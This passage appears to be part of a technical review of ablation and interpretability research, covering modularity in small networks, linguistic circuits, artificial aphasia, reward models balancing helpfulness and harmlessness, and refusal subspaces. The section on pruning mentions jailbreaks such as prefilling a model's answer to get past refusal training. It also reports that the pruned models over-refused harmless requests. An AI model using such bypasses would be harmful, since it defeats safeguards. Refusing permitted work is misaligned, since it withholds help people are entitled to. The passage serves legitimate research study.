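The main comparison uses networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks, including Anti, where the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and DM1, where it has to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks use the softplus function, which gives neurons positive activations with no upper limit, and others use tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1.

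| Parts ablated | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Measurements of single neurons had suggested the difference in the first row. For each neuron, Saha and colleagues divided the difference between its activation variances in the two tasks by their sum. By this measure, 74 per cent of softplus neurons were specialised for Anti or DM1, but only 30 per cent of tanh neurons were. Earlier researchers had concluded from such measurements that tanh networks lack modular structure. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh index only to 0.08, so individual neurons were the wrong units of analysis.

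### Could the map create the separation?

Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough map could separate any two tasks in any network. They generated random maps that stretched the activations as much as the learned maps did. In ten networks trained on motion and colour, the average index was 0.261 for maps fitted to the real answers, 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers, and 0.0009 for random maps.

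Pairs of tasks that share a computation also remained inseparable. A delayed version of DM1 requires the same comparison of stimuli but also requires memory. Across all settings tested, the highest index for DM1 and its delayed version was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. For DM1 and a version in which the network must also ignore some of the stimuli, the highest values were 0.048 and 0.002, respectively.

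One weakness of the method is that, while fitting each map, Saha and colleagues kept the version with the largest intended drops, which is close to choosing it by the index. This favours high index values, but the low values are evidence that it can't produce a double dissociation for every pair of tasks.

An index of zero, though, can mean that neither ablation had any effect, that both tasks depend on the same parts, or that one task depends on all the parts the other does and some more. In the last case, damage to the memory mechanism could impair delayed DM1 and spare DM1, but no damage could do the reverse. A researcher looking for shared variables can distinguish these cases by checking the four accuracy drops used to calculate the index.

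The clearest control uses two functions that inherently overlap. Saha and colleagues used pictures of digits in 100 artistic styles and fitted one map to separate content from style, and another to separate content from category (which digit a picture shows). Since a picture's exact content determines its category, a block that holds the content must also hold the category. They tested each block by finding a picture's nearest neighbours according to that block and counting how many shared the property of interest.

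The map for content and style separated the two. With the other map, pictures of the same category appeared among the ten nearest neighbours 1.8 times as often when using the content block as when using the category block. When Saha and colleagues applied this map to photographs in many styles, both blocks retrieved pictures with the same content almost equally well. Both blocks therefore contained information about the content, even though the fitting procedure had assigned them different coordinates.

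### What retrieval can show

The evidence from vision and language models also comes mainly from finding neighbours. Saha and colleagues say in their abstract that subspace ablation separates content from style and syntax from semantics, but they did not ablate these subspaces and measure the loss of an ability. They list this as a natural next step.

The tests on vision models used 10,000 pictures, made by combining 100 scenes with 100 styles. In Swin Base, an image transformer, the style block from an invertible map found pictures of the same style 16 times as often as the content block did, and the content block found pictures of the same scene five times as often as the style block did. With a rotation the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with whole neurons they were close to 1. Most of the other vision models had similar results, but the ResNet family, an older design, showed little separation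 of style. In language models with between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters, subspaces also separated sentences with the same grammatical structure from sentences with the same meaning far better than sets of neurons did.

These results show how the models arrange information, but a model may not use all the information it carries. In the networks trained on motion and colour, Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence, accounting for 77 per cent of its variance, and another that did almost as well for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a per cent. The style and content subspaces in Swin Base might matter much more than these single directions did, but retrieval can't show whether they do.

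### Grammar and reasoning in language models

Psychologists and linguists distinguish formal linguistic competence, the ability to produce well-formed language, from functional competence, which includes using language to reason and to recall facts. Some have suggested that language models would reason better if they used separate mechanisms for the two, as the human brain appears to. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested whether five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters already have this separation.

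They chose five tasks of each kind. A formal task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, and a functional one was to name a country's capital. For each task, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed, and kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that could do the task. Everything outside this circuit received activations from a corrupted prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet". They measured the circuit's performance as

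F = (circuit − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted).

Suppose the score is the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one. If the score is 0.9 in the intact model, −0.7 on the corrupted prompt and 0.66 with only the circuit intact, F is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues required every circuit to reach this level. The average circuit contained 0.7 to 3 per cent of the model's connections, depending on the task.

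They then compared the circuits by overlap and cross-task performance. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Cross-task performance is the value of F when the circuit for one task is used for another.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
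| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which circuit does which task |

Overlap gives little support for a common formal mechanism, because two formal circuits overlap hardly more than a formal and a functional circuit do. All the overlaps are small, but few are due to chance, since two random circuits that each contained 1 per cent of the connections would have an overlap of only about 0.005.

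Cross-task performance gives more support for a formal mechanism than circuit overlap does. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. This grouping became clearer when they built circuits from neurons or whole components instead of connections, but the evidence from overlap did not. The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, whereas a circuit that shares only a few connections with another may still perform the other's task if those few are important. Hanna and colleagues consider this a reason to take cross-task performance seriously. Even so, a formal circuit typically recovers only about a ninth of the performance on another formal task (median 0.11).

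The choice of intervention also matters. An earlier group selected the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and found that zeroing them impaired the models' language performance. Hanna and colleagues object that a few neurons in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences tends to select these neurons, and zeroing them would severely impair the model whether or not they are specific to language.

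Their procedure retains some information that would help find tradeoff variables. They rank connections by the absolute size of their effects, so a circuit can include connections that hurt performance on the task. A connection that helps with grammar but hinders recall of facts counts as shared, and the overlap doesn't show that its effects are opposite. Comparing the signs across tasks would be an easy way to find candidates, but each would need a direct test because the estimated effects are rough.

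### Artificial aphasia

Brain damage can cause aphasia, a loss of language ability. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short fragments with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to produce these two types separately in 11 language models by disabling attention heads.

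The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia. They added a class for output that only a broken machine would produce, such as endless repetition. They then asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The search for a lesion took three steps:

1. Zero each head alone and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier assigns the resulting answer to the target type.
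2. Disable heads together in that order until the probability of the target type exceeds one half.
3. Restore any heads that aren't needed to keep it there.

The search produced Broca-like answers, with broken grammar, in 15 of 22 combinations of model and prompt, and Wernicke-like answers, with broken meaning, in 17. The lesions that produced the two kinds of answer overlapped heavily, which weakens the case for a double dissociation. In the typical pair, 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one, and the total number of shared heads was three times what chance would produce. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93 between the two effects.

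Part of that correlation may come from the classifier, whose five probabilities add up to one. Damage that lowers the probability of normal speech has to raise the probability of at least one other class, and may raise several. The correlation may therefore largely reflect how much each head matters for fluent speech in general.

The dissociation also disappeared on new prompts, which is a stronger reason to doubt it. The lesions still damaged language, but only one of 184 answers showed the type of aphasia the search was meant to produce. The search had evidently found heads whose removal produced a particular kind of error in one answer, rather than heads for grammar or meaning. Selective effects found by a long search carry this risk, as the discussion of Plaut's network and of trained weight masks suggested.

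The researchers had more success adding a direction to the activations of an intact model. They calculated the Broca direction by subtracting the average activations for healthy speakers' transcripts from the average for transcripts of people with Broca's aphasia, and did the same for Wernicke's. On new prompts, the classifier identified the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 when the same models were lesioned.

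The two directions were also similar, with a median cosine between 0.79 and 0.90, where 1 means identical directions. After the researchers subtracted a general aphasia direction from both, the remainders pointed away from each other, with median cosines between −0.65 and −0.41. This subtraction is bound to produce some opposition, because the general direction is an average over the types. If Broca's and Wernicke's were the only types, the remainders would be exact opposites. However, adding the Wernicke remainder alone made the answer Wernicke-like for all 11 models and both prompts, so it did affect the type of error. These results fit a large shared effect with a smaller difference between the types better than they fit two separate mechanisms.

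Researchers disagree about how closely damaged models resemble patients. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that Yang and colleagues (2026) reproduced individual patients' patterns of error in picture naming by damaging different layers. Roll and colleagues (2026) used a test battery for aphasia and concluded that the models' errors don't genuinely resemble those of patients. Picture naming requires producing one word at a time, which may explain part of the disagreement.

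### Weights that support harmful answers

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around this with a jailbreak, such as starting the model's answer for it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked which weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once refusal has failed. They tested models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

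For each weight w, they calculated w × ∂L/∂w, where L measures how poorly the model predicts a set of harmful answers. A strongly negative value means that zeroing the weight should make those answers less likely. They also scored every weight on harmless instructions, ignoring the sign. They then zeroed the weights with the top scores on the harmful answers, except those that also had top scores on the harmless instructions.

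The final set contained between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Zeroing them sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak and left most other abilities largely intact. Zeroing a random set of similar size, or the next weights in the ranking, did not have the same effect. Zeroing weights chosen from examples of malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer depend on some of the same weights.

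The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues also found a double dissociation between writing harmful answers and refusing to write them, since pruning for either one left the other largely intact. Further training on harmful examples restored most of the models' ability to write harmful answers, which suggests that pruning had disrupted this ability but left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

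Pruning had side effects. Of the general abilities, instruction following declined the most. The pruned models also refused too often, rejecting requests for harmless financial advice and requests to explain or detect harm. Orgad and colleagues had to bypass these refusals to measure how well the models could explain and detect harm. When they disabled refusal in the pruned models, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text.

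Orgad and colleagues infer from the pruned models' excessive refusal that some of the pruned weights normally hold refusal back. Removing these weights makes a model safer on harmful requests but less useful on harmless ones, so they may help set the balance between safety and usefulness. Increased refusal can't fully explain the drop in harmful answers, though, because harmful answers also declined when the models could no longer refuse.

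The selection rule leaves out other candidates. Suppose zeroing each of four weights changes the two losses as follows, where a positive number means worse predictions.

| Weight | Change in loss on harmful answers | Change in loss on harmless answers | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | Zeroes it |
| 2 | +2 | +2 | Keeps it |
| 3 | +2 | −2 | Keeps it |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | Keeps it |

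Weight 2 is shared, so the rule protects it to avoid damaging other abilities. The rule also protects weight 3, even though it has opposite effects on the two losses, because the scores for harmless text ignore the sign. Zeroing weight 3 would have made harmful answers harder to produce and harmless ones easier. Weight 4 suppresses harmful answers, so it is never a candidate for pruning. Because the pruned weights are a set difference, they will look more specific than the mechanism they belong to. Orgad and colleagues do not claim to have found the full mechanism, and they note that the model collapses with only these weights.

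The subtraction doesn't guarantee that pruning will work. The same method could not remove factual knowledge without damaging other abilities. The results also varied with training. Making harmful answers rarer generally reduced general ability more in models trained only to predict text than in versions later trained to behave safely. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, a separation that didn't depend on refusal appeared once training included comparisons between better and worse answers. Larger models also showed more separation. A double dissociation found in one trained model may therefore not hold for an earlier version of it.

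### Sparse training

If training affects how separable two functions are, researchers may be able to encourage separation on purpose. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, did this by penalizing the absolute size of every weight, which drives many weights to almost zero. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and calculated a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once from two binary numbers, a and b.

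For each task, they zeroed each weight in turn and selected the quarter of each layer's weights that had the largest effect on that task's output, excluding any with almost no effect. They then calculated a score that rises as the weights' importance becomes concentrated on single tasks. After training without the penalty, the score was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 for the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers. With a strong penalty, it rose to 0.88 for the third layer and was intermediate for the second, while the first layer's weights were still used for several tasks. Penalising the square of each weight, which shrinks weights without eliminating them, produced much less specialisation.

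The architecture may account for some of the difference between layers. Each task has its own part of the output, so late weights can serve one task by feeding only that part. Early weights process the two numbers that every task uses.

Shi and colleagues tested the weights selected for each task by keeping them and zeroing the others. The network kept most of its accuracy on that task and did less well on the rest. This shows that the selected weights are nearly enough for their task, but not that removing them would leave performance on the other tasks intact, which a double dissociation requires. The scoring also limits how large the contrast can be, because it counts each binary digit separately and a network that guesses will get many digits right.

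In a further experiment on tradeoffs, Shi and colleagues multiplied one task's weight in the training loss by five and compared the results with equal weighting.

| Task given more weight | Accuracy on that task | Average accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | Fell | Fell |
| ab | Rose | Rose |
| a² | Rose | Fell |
| b² | Rose | Fell |
| a(a + b) | Rose | Rose |

Only giving more loss weight to one of the two squares produced a tradeoff. In those two cases, the selected network weights were also less specific to their tasks than when ab or a(a + b) had more loss weight, as would be expected if the conflict arose in shared network weights. But this evidence comes from only a few conditions, and the intervention changed more than the balance between tasks. Setting one task's loss weight to five while leaving the sparsity penalty unchanged weakened the penalty relative to the combined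 task losses, which may have helped all the tasks in some cases.

Shi and colleagues also found that a tradeoff did not simply give more weights to the favoured task and fewer to the rest. In the earlier example with a, b and s, for instance, making L_A count five times as much as L_B would move s from 0.5 to 0.83 without changing the number of components each objective needs. To find a tradeoff variable like s, a researcher would have to track the values of the shared weights, not just count the weights each task uses.

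### Specific parts and important parts

Saha and colleagues ablated the residual block as well as the two task blocks in their networks for motion and colour, so their results allow a direct comparison of importance and specificity. The last two columns below are calculated from their average accuracies.

| Block removed | Loss on motion | Loss on colour | Total loss | Difference between losses |
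|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 36.4 points | 3.6 points | 40.0 | 32.8 |
| Colour | 2.6 points | 31.4 points | 34.0 | 28.8 |
| Residual | 14.8 points | 15.2 points | 30.0 | 0.4 |

Removing the residual does almost as much total damage as removing the colour block, but the damage is barely specific to either task, so a search for specialised parts would miss the residual. The residual is much larger than the other blocks, so the total damage doesn't show that each of its dimensions is important. Saha and colleagues suggest that a residual can hold information irrelevant to both tasks, computations that both tasks share, or spare copies of information found elsewhere. Equal damage to both tasks rules out a residual that is entirely irrelevant, but doesn't distinguish between the other two possibilities.

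The language models that Hanna and colleagues studied also have parts that matter for every task they tested. All the blocks of ordinary neurons appeared in every task's circuit, and most of the connections that the circuits shared were between these blocks. Leaving out the shared connections cut the circuits to half their size or less. But all the tasks may need the same thing from these connections, so the connections aren't necessarily tradeoff variables.

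In the networks for motion and colour, the context signal controls which task the network performs. If a researcher fixed it at "motion", the network would report motion even on trials that asked for colour. Saha and colleagues found a direction that predicted the context almost perfectly, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a per cent. One likely reason is that the signal enters the network again at every time step, so the network can recover what the ablation removed. Judged by accuracy after ablation, this direction is neither important nor specific, even though it carries the signal that selects the task. Replacing the signal with its opposite throughout the network would test its role better than deleting one direction that carries it.

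## Experiments that look for shared variables directly

Finding a variable that sets the balance between two objectives is easier when the objectives conflict. Companies want chatbots to be both helpful and harmless, but a chatbot that answers every request will sometimes assist with a crime, and one that refuses every alarming request will turn away people with innocent questions. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained some models on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both, then looked for neurons that the two objectives share.

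### Reward models with one objective or two

A reward model is a language model with an extra output that scores a response to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train chatbots. The reward model itself learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. If it gives the preferred response a score of r⁺ and the other a score of r⁻, its loss on the pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

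The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2.

Tanwar and Atanasova used a public set of such pairs that has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Starting from the same pretrained language model, they trained a helpful model on the first part, a harmless model on the second and a mixed model on both. They trained each kind of model three times for each of three sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, another family of small language models, making 54 models in total. They then tested the models on 17 chat and reasoning tasks, which they count as helpfulness tasks, and eight safety tasks, which they count as harmlessness tasks.

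The mixed models often did worse on a task than the better of the two specialists, and Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives interfere with each other. Two of the safety tasks suggest a different interpretation. They come from XSTest, which contains prompts that a chatbot should refuse and prompts that it should answer despite their alarming words. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be of the second kind. The reward model has to score the refusal higher in the first task and the answer higher in the second.

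| Model | Accuracy when it should refuse | Accuracy when it should answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpful | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

On each task alone, the mixed model did worse than one of the specialists. But the harmless model preferred refusals almost regardless of the prompt, and the helpful model preferred answers. The mixed model could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, while neither specialist did much better than guessing, which would average 50 per cent. In the smoke alarm analogy, training on both objectives gave the model a better reading as well as a threshold between the two extremes.

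The same problem affects a measure that Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioural retention. They took the items that at least one specialist got right and calculated what percentage the mixed model also got right. The average was 62 per cent on harmlessness tasks and 57 per cent on helpfulness tasks. But a model that always prefers refusing and one that always prefers answering will together get every XSTest prompt right, so low retention doesn't necessarily mean the mixed model lost an ability.

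### Removing the shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova calculated every neuron's average activation in the helpful model on helpfulness data and in the harmless model on harmlessness data. They selected the top 10 per cent in each case as the neurons for that objective. About 50 per cent of the neurons in at least one set were in both.

Two random tenths of a network's neurons would overlap by only about 5 per cent. But the selected neurons cluster in the late layers, which makes chance overlap more likely. Tanwar and Atanasova therefore drew random neurons in the same proportions across layers as the selected ones, and these sets overlapped by 30 per cent. The real overlap is well above chance, though much of it reflects the neurons' concentration in the late layers.

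They then zeroed three sets of neurons in the mixed models, which had scored 61.0 per cent on harmlessness tasks and 50.5 per cent on helpfulness tasks.

| Neurons removed | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmless only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpful only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the shared neurons drive the tension between the objectives. The averages suggest that these neurons are important for both, but that doesn't establish that they also set the balance. The results for the two XSTest tasks suggest that different neurons do.

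| Neurons removed from the mixed model | Accuracy when it should refuse | Accuracy when it should answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 62.3% | 74.8% |
| Shared | 61.8% | 56.5% | 59.2% |
| Harmless only | 82.3% | 68.5% | 75.4% |
| Helpful only | 86.5% | 60.7% | 73.6% |

Removing the shared neurons made the models worse at both tasks. Removing the harmless-only neurons made them worse at refusing and better at answering, and the average hardly changed. This is what removing a tradeoff variable should do, because the models leaned further towards answering but could still tell the prompts apart as well as before. Removing the harmless-only neurons had the same effect on a similar pair of tasks in another benchmark, where the refusing score fell 4.8 points and the answering score rose 9.7. Across all eight harmlessness tasks, six scores fell and two rose, so the average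 change was only −1.2.

A general loss of information can't explain this pattern, because it would pull accuracy on a choice between two responses towards 50 per cent. Accuracy on the XSTest prompts that the models should answer instead rose from 62.3 to 68.5 per cent.

The clearest sign of a tradeoff therefore came from neurons that the analysis had classified as belonging to one objective. This is possible because a neuron counts as harmless-only if it is highly active in the harmless specialist and less active in the helpful one, but the same neuron can still affect both refusing and answering in the mixed model. The evidence is limited because Tanwar and Atanasova give no margin of error for the changes on single tasks and only switched the neurons off. If these neurons set the balance, strengthening them should make the models refuse more and answer less.

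### Set sizes and zero ablation

The comparison between shared and unshared neurons may not be fair, because the groups may differ in size. If the helpful and harmless sets each contained 300 neurons and had 200 in common, the overlap would be 50 per cent of the 400 distinct neurons, but there would be 200 shared neurons and only 100 in each of the other groups. Tanwar and Atanasova also write that the shared neurons make up less than 5 per cent of the network, which would fit three groups of roughly equal size, but the overlap would then be only about a third. They don't report how many neurons each group contains, and they did not repeat this experiment with random sets of matching sizes.

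If damage grew in proportion to the number of neurons removed, removing twice as many would do twice the damage. Removing the shared neurons did about eight times as much damage on harmlessness tasks as removing the harmless-only neurons, so the number of neurons alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But damage can grow faster than the number removed, as it did when researchers removed pairs of neurons from the digit-recognition network, and only a matched control can show how much faster.

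The ablation method may also favour the shared neurons. The selection picks neurons with high average activations, and shared neurons rank near the top in both specialists. Zero ablation therefore tends to disturb them most, whether or not they carry much information.

Tanwar and Atanasova also tried mean ablation, but chose zero ablation because its results varied less between models. The two methods sometimes gave very different results. In the mixed version of SmolLM2-360M, accuracy on held-out preference pairs after removing the top neurons was 50.9 per cent with zero ablation and 6.7 per cent with mean ablation. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so with mean ablation the model must have reversed most of its preferences or given many pairs equal scores. Either would be worth explaining before choosing between the methods.

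The gains that Tanwar and Atanasova found after zero ablation are weak evidence for their claim that the neurons for each objective suppress the other. Removing the harmless neurons from the harmless models lowered their average score on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. But 17 of the 25 tasks are choices between two responses, and on these ablation moved accuracy closer to the 50 per cent expected from guessing in 16 cases for the harmless models and in all 17 for the helpful ones. Guessing would raise the score of a model that had been right only 5.8 per cent of the time.

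The effects also varied between models. The harmless versions of SmolLM2-1.7B lost 24.5 points on average on harmlessness tasks, while those of GPT-2 large lost nothing. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, so it is unclear which pattern, if either, would hold in a much larger reward model.

### Whether the shared neurons cooperate or conflict

Two objectives can share a neuron because both need the same information from it, or because each would give it a different value. Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching to distinguish these cases. All three versions of a model started from the same pretrained network, so a neuron in one version has a natural counterpart in the others. The test has four steps:

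1. Run the mixed model with its shared neurons set to the values they take in the helpful model, and record whether accuracy on a task rises or falls.
2. Repeat this with values from the harmless model.
3. Score the task +1 if both changes go in the same direction, −1 if they go in opposite directions, and 0 if neither has an effect.
4. Average the scores over tasks and models, and compare the result with the average for random neurons.

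| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random control for shared | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Unshared | 0.375 | 0.029 |
| Random control for unshared | 0.000 | 0.019 |

On harmlessness tasks, a score of −0.5 means about three opposite changes for every change in the same direction. None of the eight tasks had a positive score, so the result doesn't come from one or two unusual tasks. On helpfulness tasks, changes in the same and opposite directions were almost equally common, and the difference from random neurons was small, so almost all the evidence for conflict comes from the harmlessness tasks.

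Even there, opposite changes don't establish a tradeoff, because the score compares two sources of values on one task. A tradeoff is a difference between two tasks when the values come from one source. The numbers in the invented cases below are changes in accuracy.

| | Harmless values: refusing, answering | Helpful values: refusing, answering | Score on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeoff | +5, −5 | −5, +5 | −1 |
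| No tradeoff | +5, +5 | −5, −5 | −1 |

In the second case, the harmless model has better values for both tasks. The first case seems more likely, given how strongly the specialists leaned towards refusing or answering, but the published scores are consistent with both. Reporting the size and sign of each change would show which case is correct.

### How removing one kind of refusal affects the others

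The same question arises when developers try to change one behaviour of a finished chatbot without changing the others. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of such changes in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its main experiments used five kinds of request that chatbots tend to refuse: dangerous content, copyrighted material, sexual content, deception, and anything else against a platform's policy.

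For each request, they recorded the model's activations once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, then took the difference. The two directions that captured the most variation in these differences became the subspace for that kind of request. Sharma and colleagues removed one subspace at a time and measured the change in

margin = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY).

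| Model | Change for the same kind of request | Average change for the other kinds | Change after removing a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

A change of 4 in the margin multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 55. Removing the subspace for one kind of request affected the other kinds almost as much, so none of the five subspaces was specific to its kind of request.

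Much of this result follows from how Sharma and colleagues built the subspaces. All five come from the difference between complying and refusing, so each contains some of the model's general direction for that decision. Removing any of them therefore damages a variable that all five kinds of refusal use. Sharma and colleagues also took out the decision directions and measured how much the subspaces still overlapped, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B, compared with 0.0005 for random subspaces, so the kinds of refusal share more than the final decision. But the subspaces removed for the table still contained the decision directions, so the table doesn't show how much the rest of the overlap matters.

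Overlap predicted side effects poorly. The correlation between overlap and the size of the side effects was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, so overlap accounted for roughly 12 and 4 per cent of the variation. A third large model, Mistral-Small-24B, followed a different pattern. One reason overlap is a poor guide is that it is symmetrical, so it cannot capture side effects that are stronger in one direction than the other. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deception strongly affected refusals of dangerous and sexual requests, but removing the subspace for either kind of refusal had little effect on deception. Side effects were strongest when two subspaces overlapped and the one removed also lay close to the decision directions.

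This also matters for Tanwar and Atanasova's 50 per cent overlap. Counting shared neurons or measuring the angles between subspaces can suggest where to look, but a researcher still has to change the shared part to learn what it does.

The decision directions are an obvious place to look for a tradeoff, because a model that refuses more readily will also refuse harmless requests more often. These experiments couldn't measure that effect, since the prompts in the main set were all designed to provoke refusals. Adding harmless prompts with alarming words, like those in XSTest, would show how the model's responses to both kinds of prompt change with its tendency to refuse.

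### A hub that many tasks use

Some shared variables serve a wide range of tasks without any sign of conflict. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a large collection of them in Anthropic's Claude models. They started from a theory in neuroscience that the brain has a global workspace, a limited store of information that many specialised processes can read. They looked for something similar in language models among the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

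Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects what the model says later. Let h be the residual stream at some layer and position t, and let h_final be the stream at the last layer and a position t′, which is either the same or later. The lens is the average rate of change of one with respect to the other,

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t),

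taken over many positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to say "spider" at some point. The averaging matters because it removes effects that depend on one particular text.

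The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations but has a large effect on some tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

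Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the rest of the activation could do the same job. In 90 such questions, they found the model's full representation of the unspoken concept and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept changed the answer to match in 61 per cent of cases, although this part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. That fell to 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space values fixed during the swap, so most of the remainder's effect had also passed through the J-space.

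They also tested whether one variable serves several tasks. They made the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and number words. The answer changed correctly in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly active in the J-space, and the swap worked least often for number words.

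### What suppressing the hub impairs

In the selectivity experiments, Gurnee and colleagues tested which uses of a piece of information depend on the J-space. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Over eight passages, the swap changed the answers to both kinds of question in essentially every trial and left the other two tasks largely unaffected.

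A second experiment used line lengths, which the model has to track by counting characters when it continues a text with lines of about equal length. In one example, it answered "46" when asked for the length of a line, and "65" after the researchers replaced the J-space directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The same swap did not change where it broke a line. The results were similar over 11 passages. The model evidently also holds the line length in some other form, so ablating the J-space would not reveal everything that depends on the line length.

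In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, so that any damage would come from lost reasoning rather than lost vocabulary. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Across 14 tasks, the effects divided as follows.

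| Almost unaffected | Fell well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-step reasoning |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Recalling answers to trivia questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies and decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

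The ablation hurt performance on school-level maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

This is a single dissociation, so the tasks in the second column may just be easier to disrupt in general. Most of them require producing something new, whereas most of those in the first column require only choosing or judging something already in the prompt. The language and line-length experiments are stronger evidence because they compare uses of the same information in the same passage.

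### Objections to calling it a workspace

Anthropic invited outside comments on the study, including some from two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and the original draft had not shown this for the J-space. A later experiment with mixtures of two country names partly addresses that gap, since the activations switched sharply from one country to the other about a third of the way through the layers. The J-space also seems large, with about 25 active directions at a time, whereas most estimates for human working memory are three or four items, though several directions may express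 one idea. The brain also sustains its workspace with loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token.

The workspace theory predicts neurons dedicated to the workspace, but the J-space consists of directions that involve the same neurons the network uses for everything else. Ablating whole neurons would therefore probably miss it, as in the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied.

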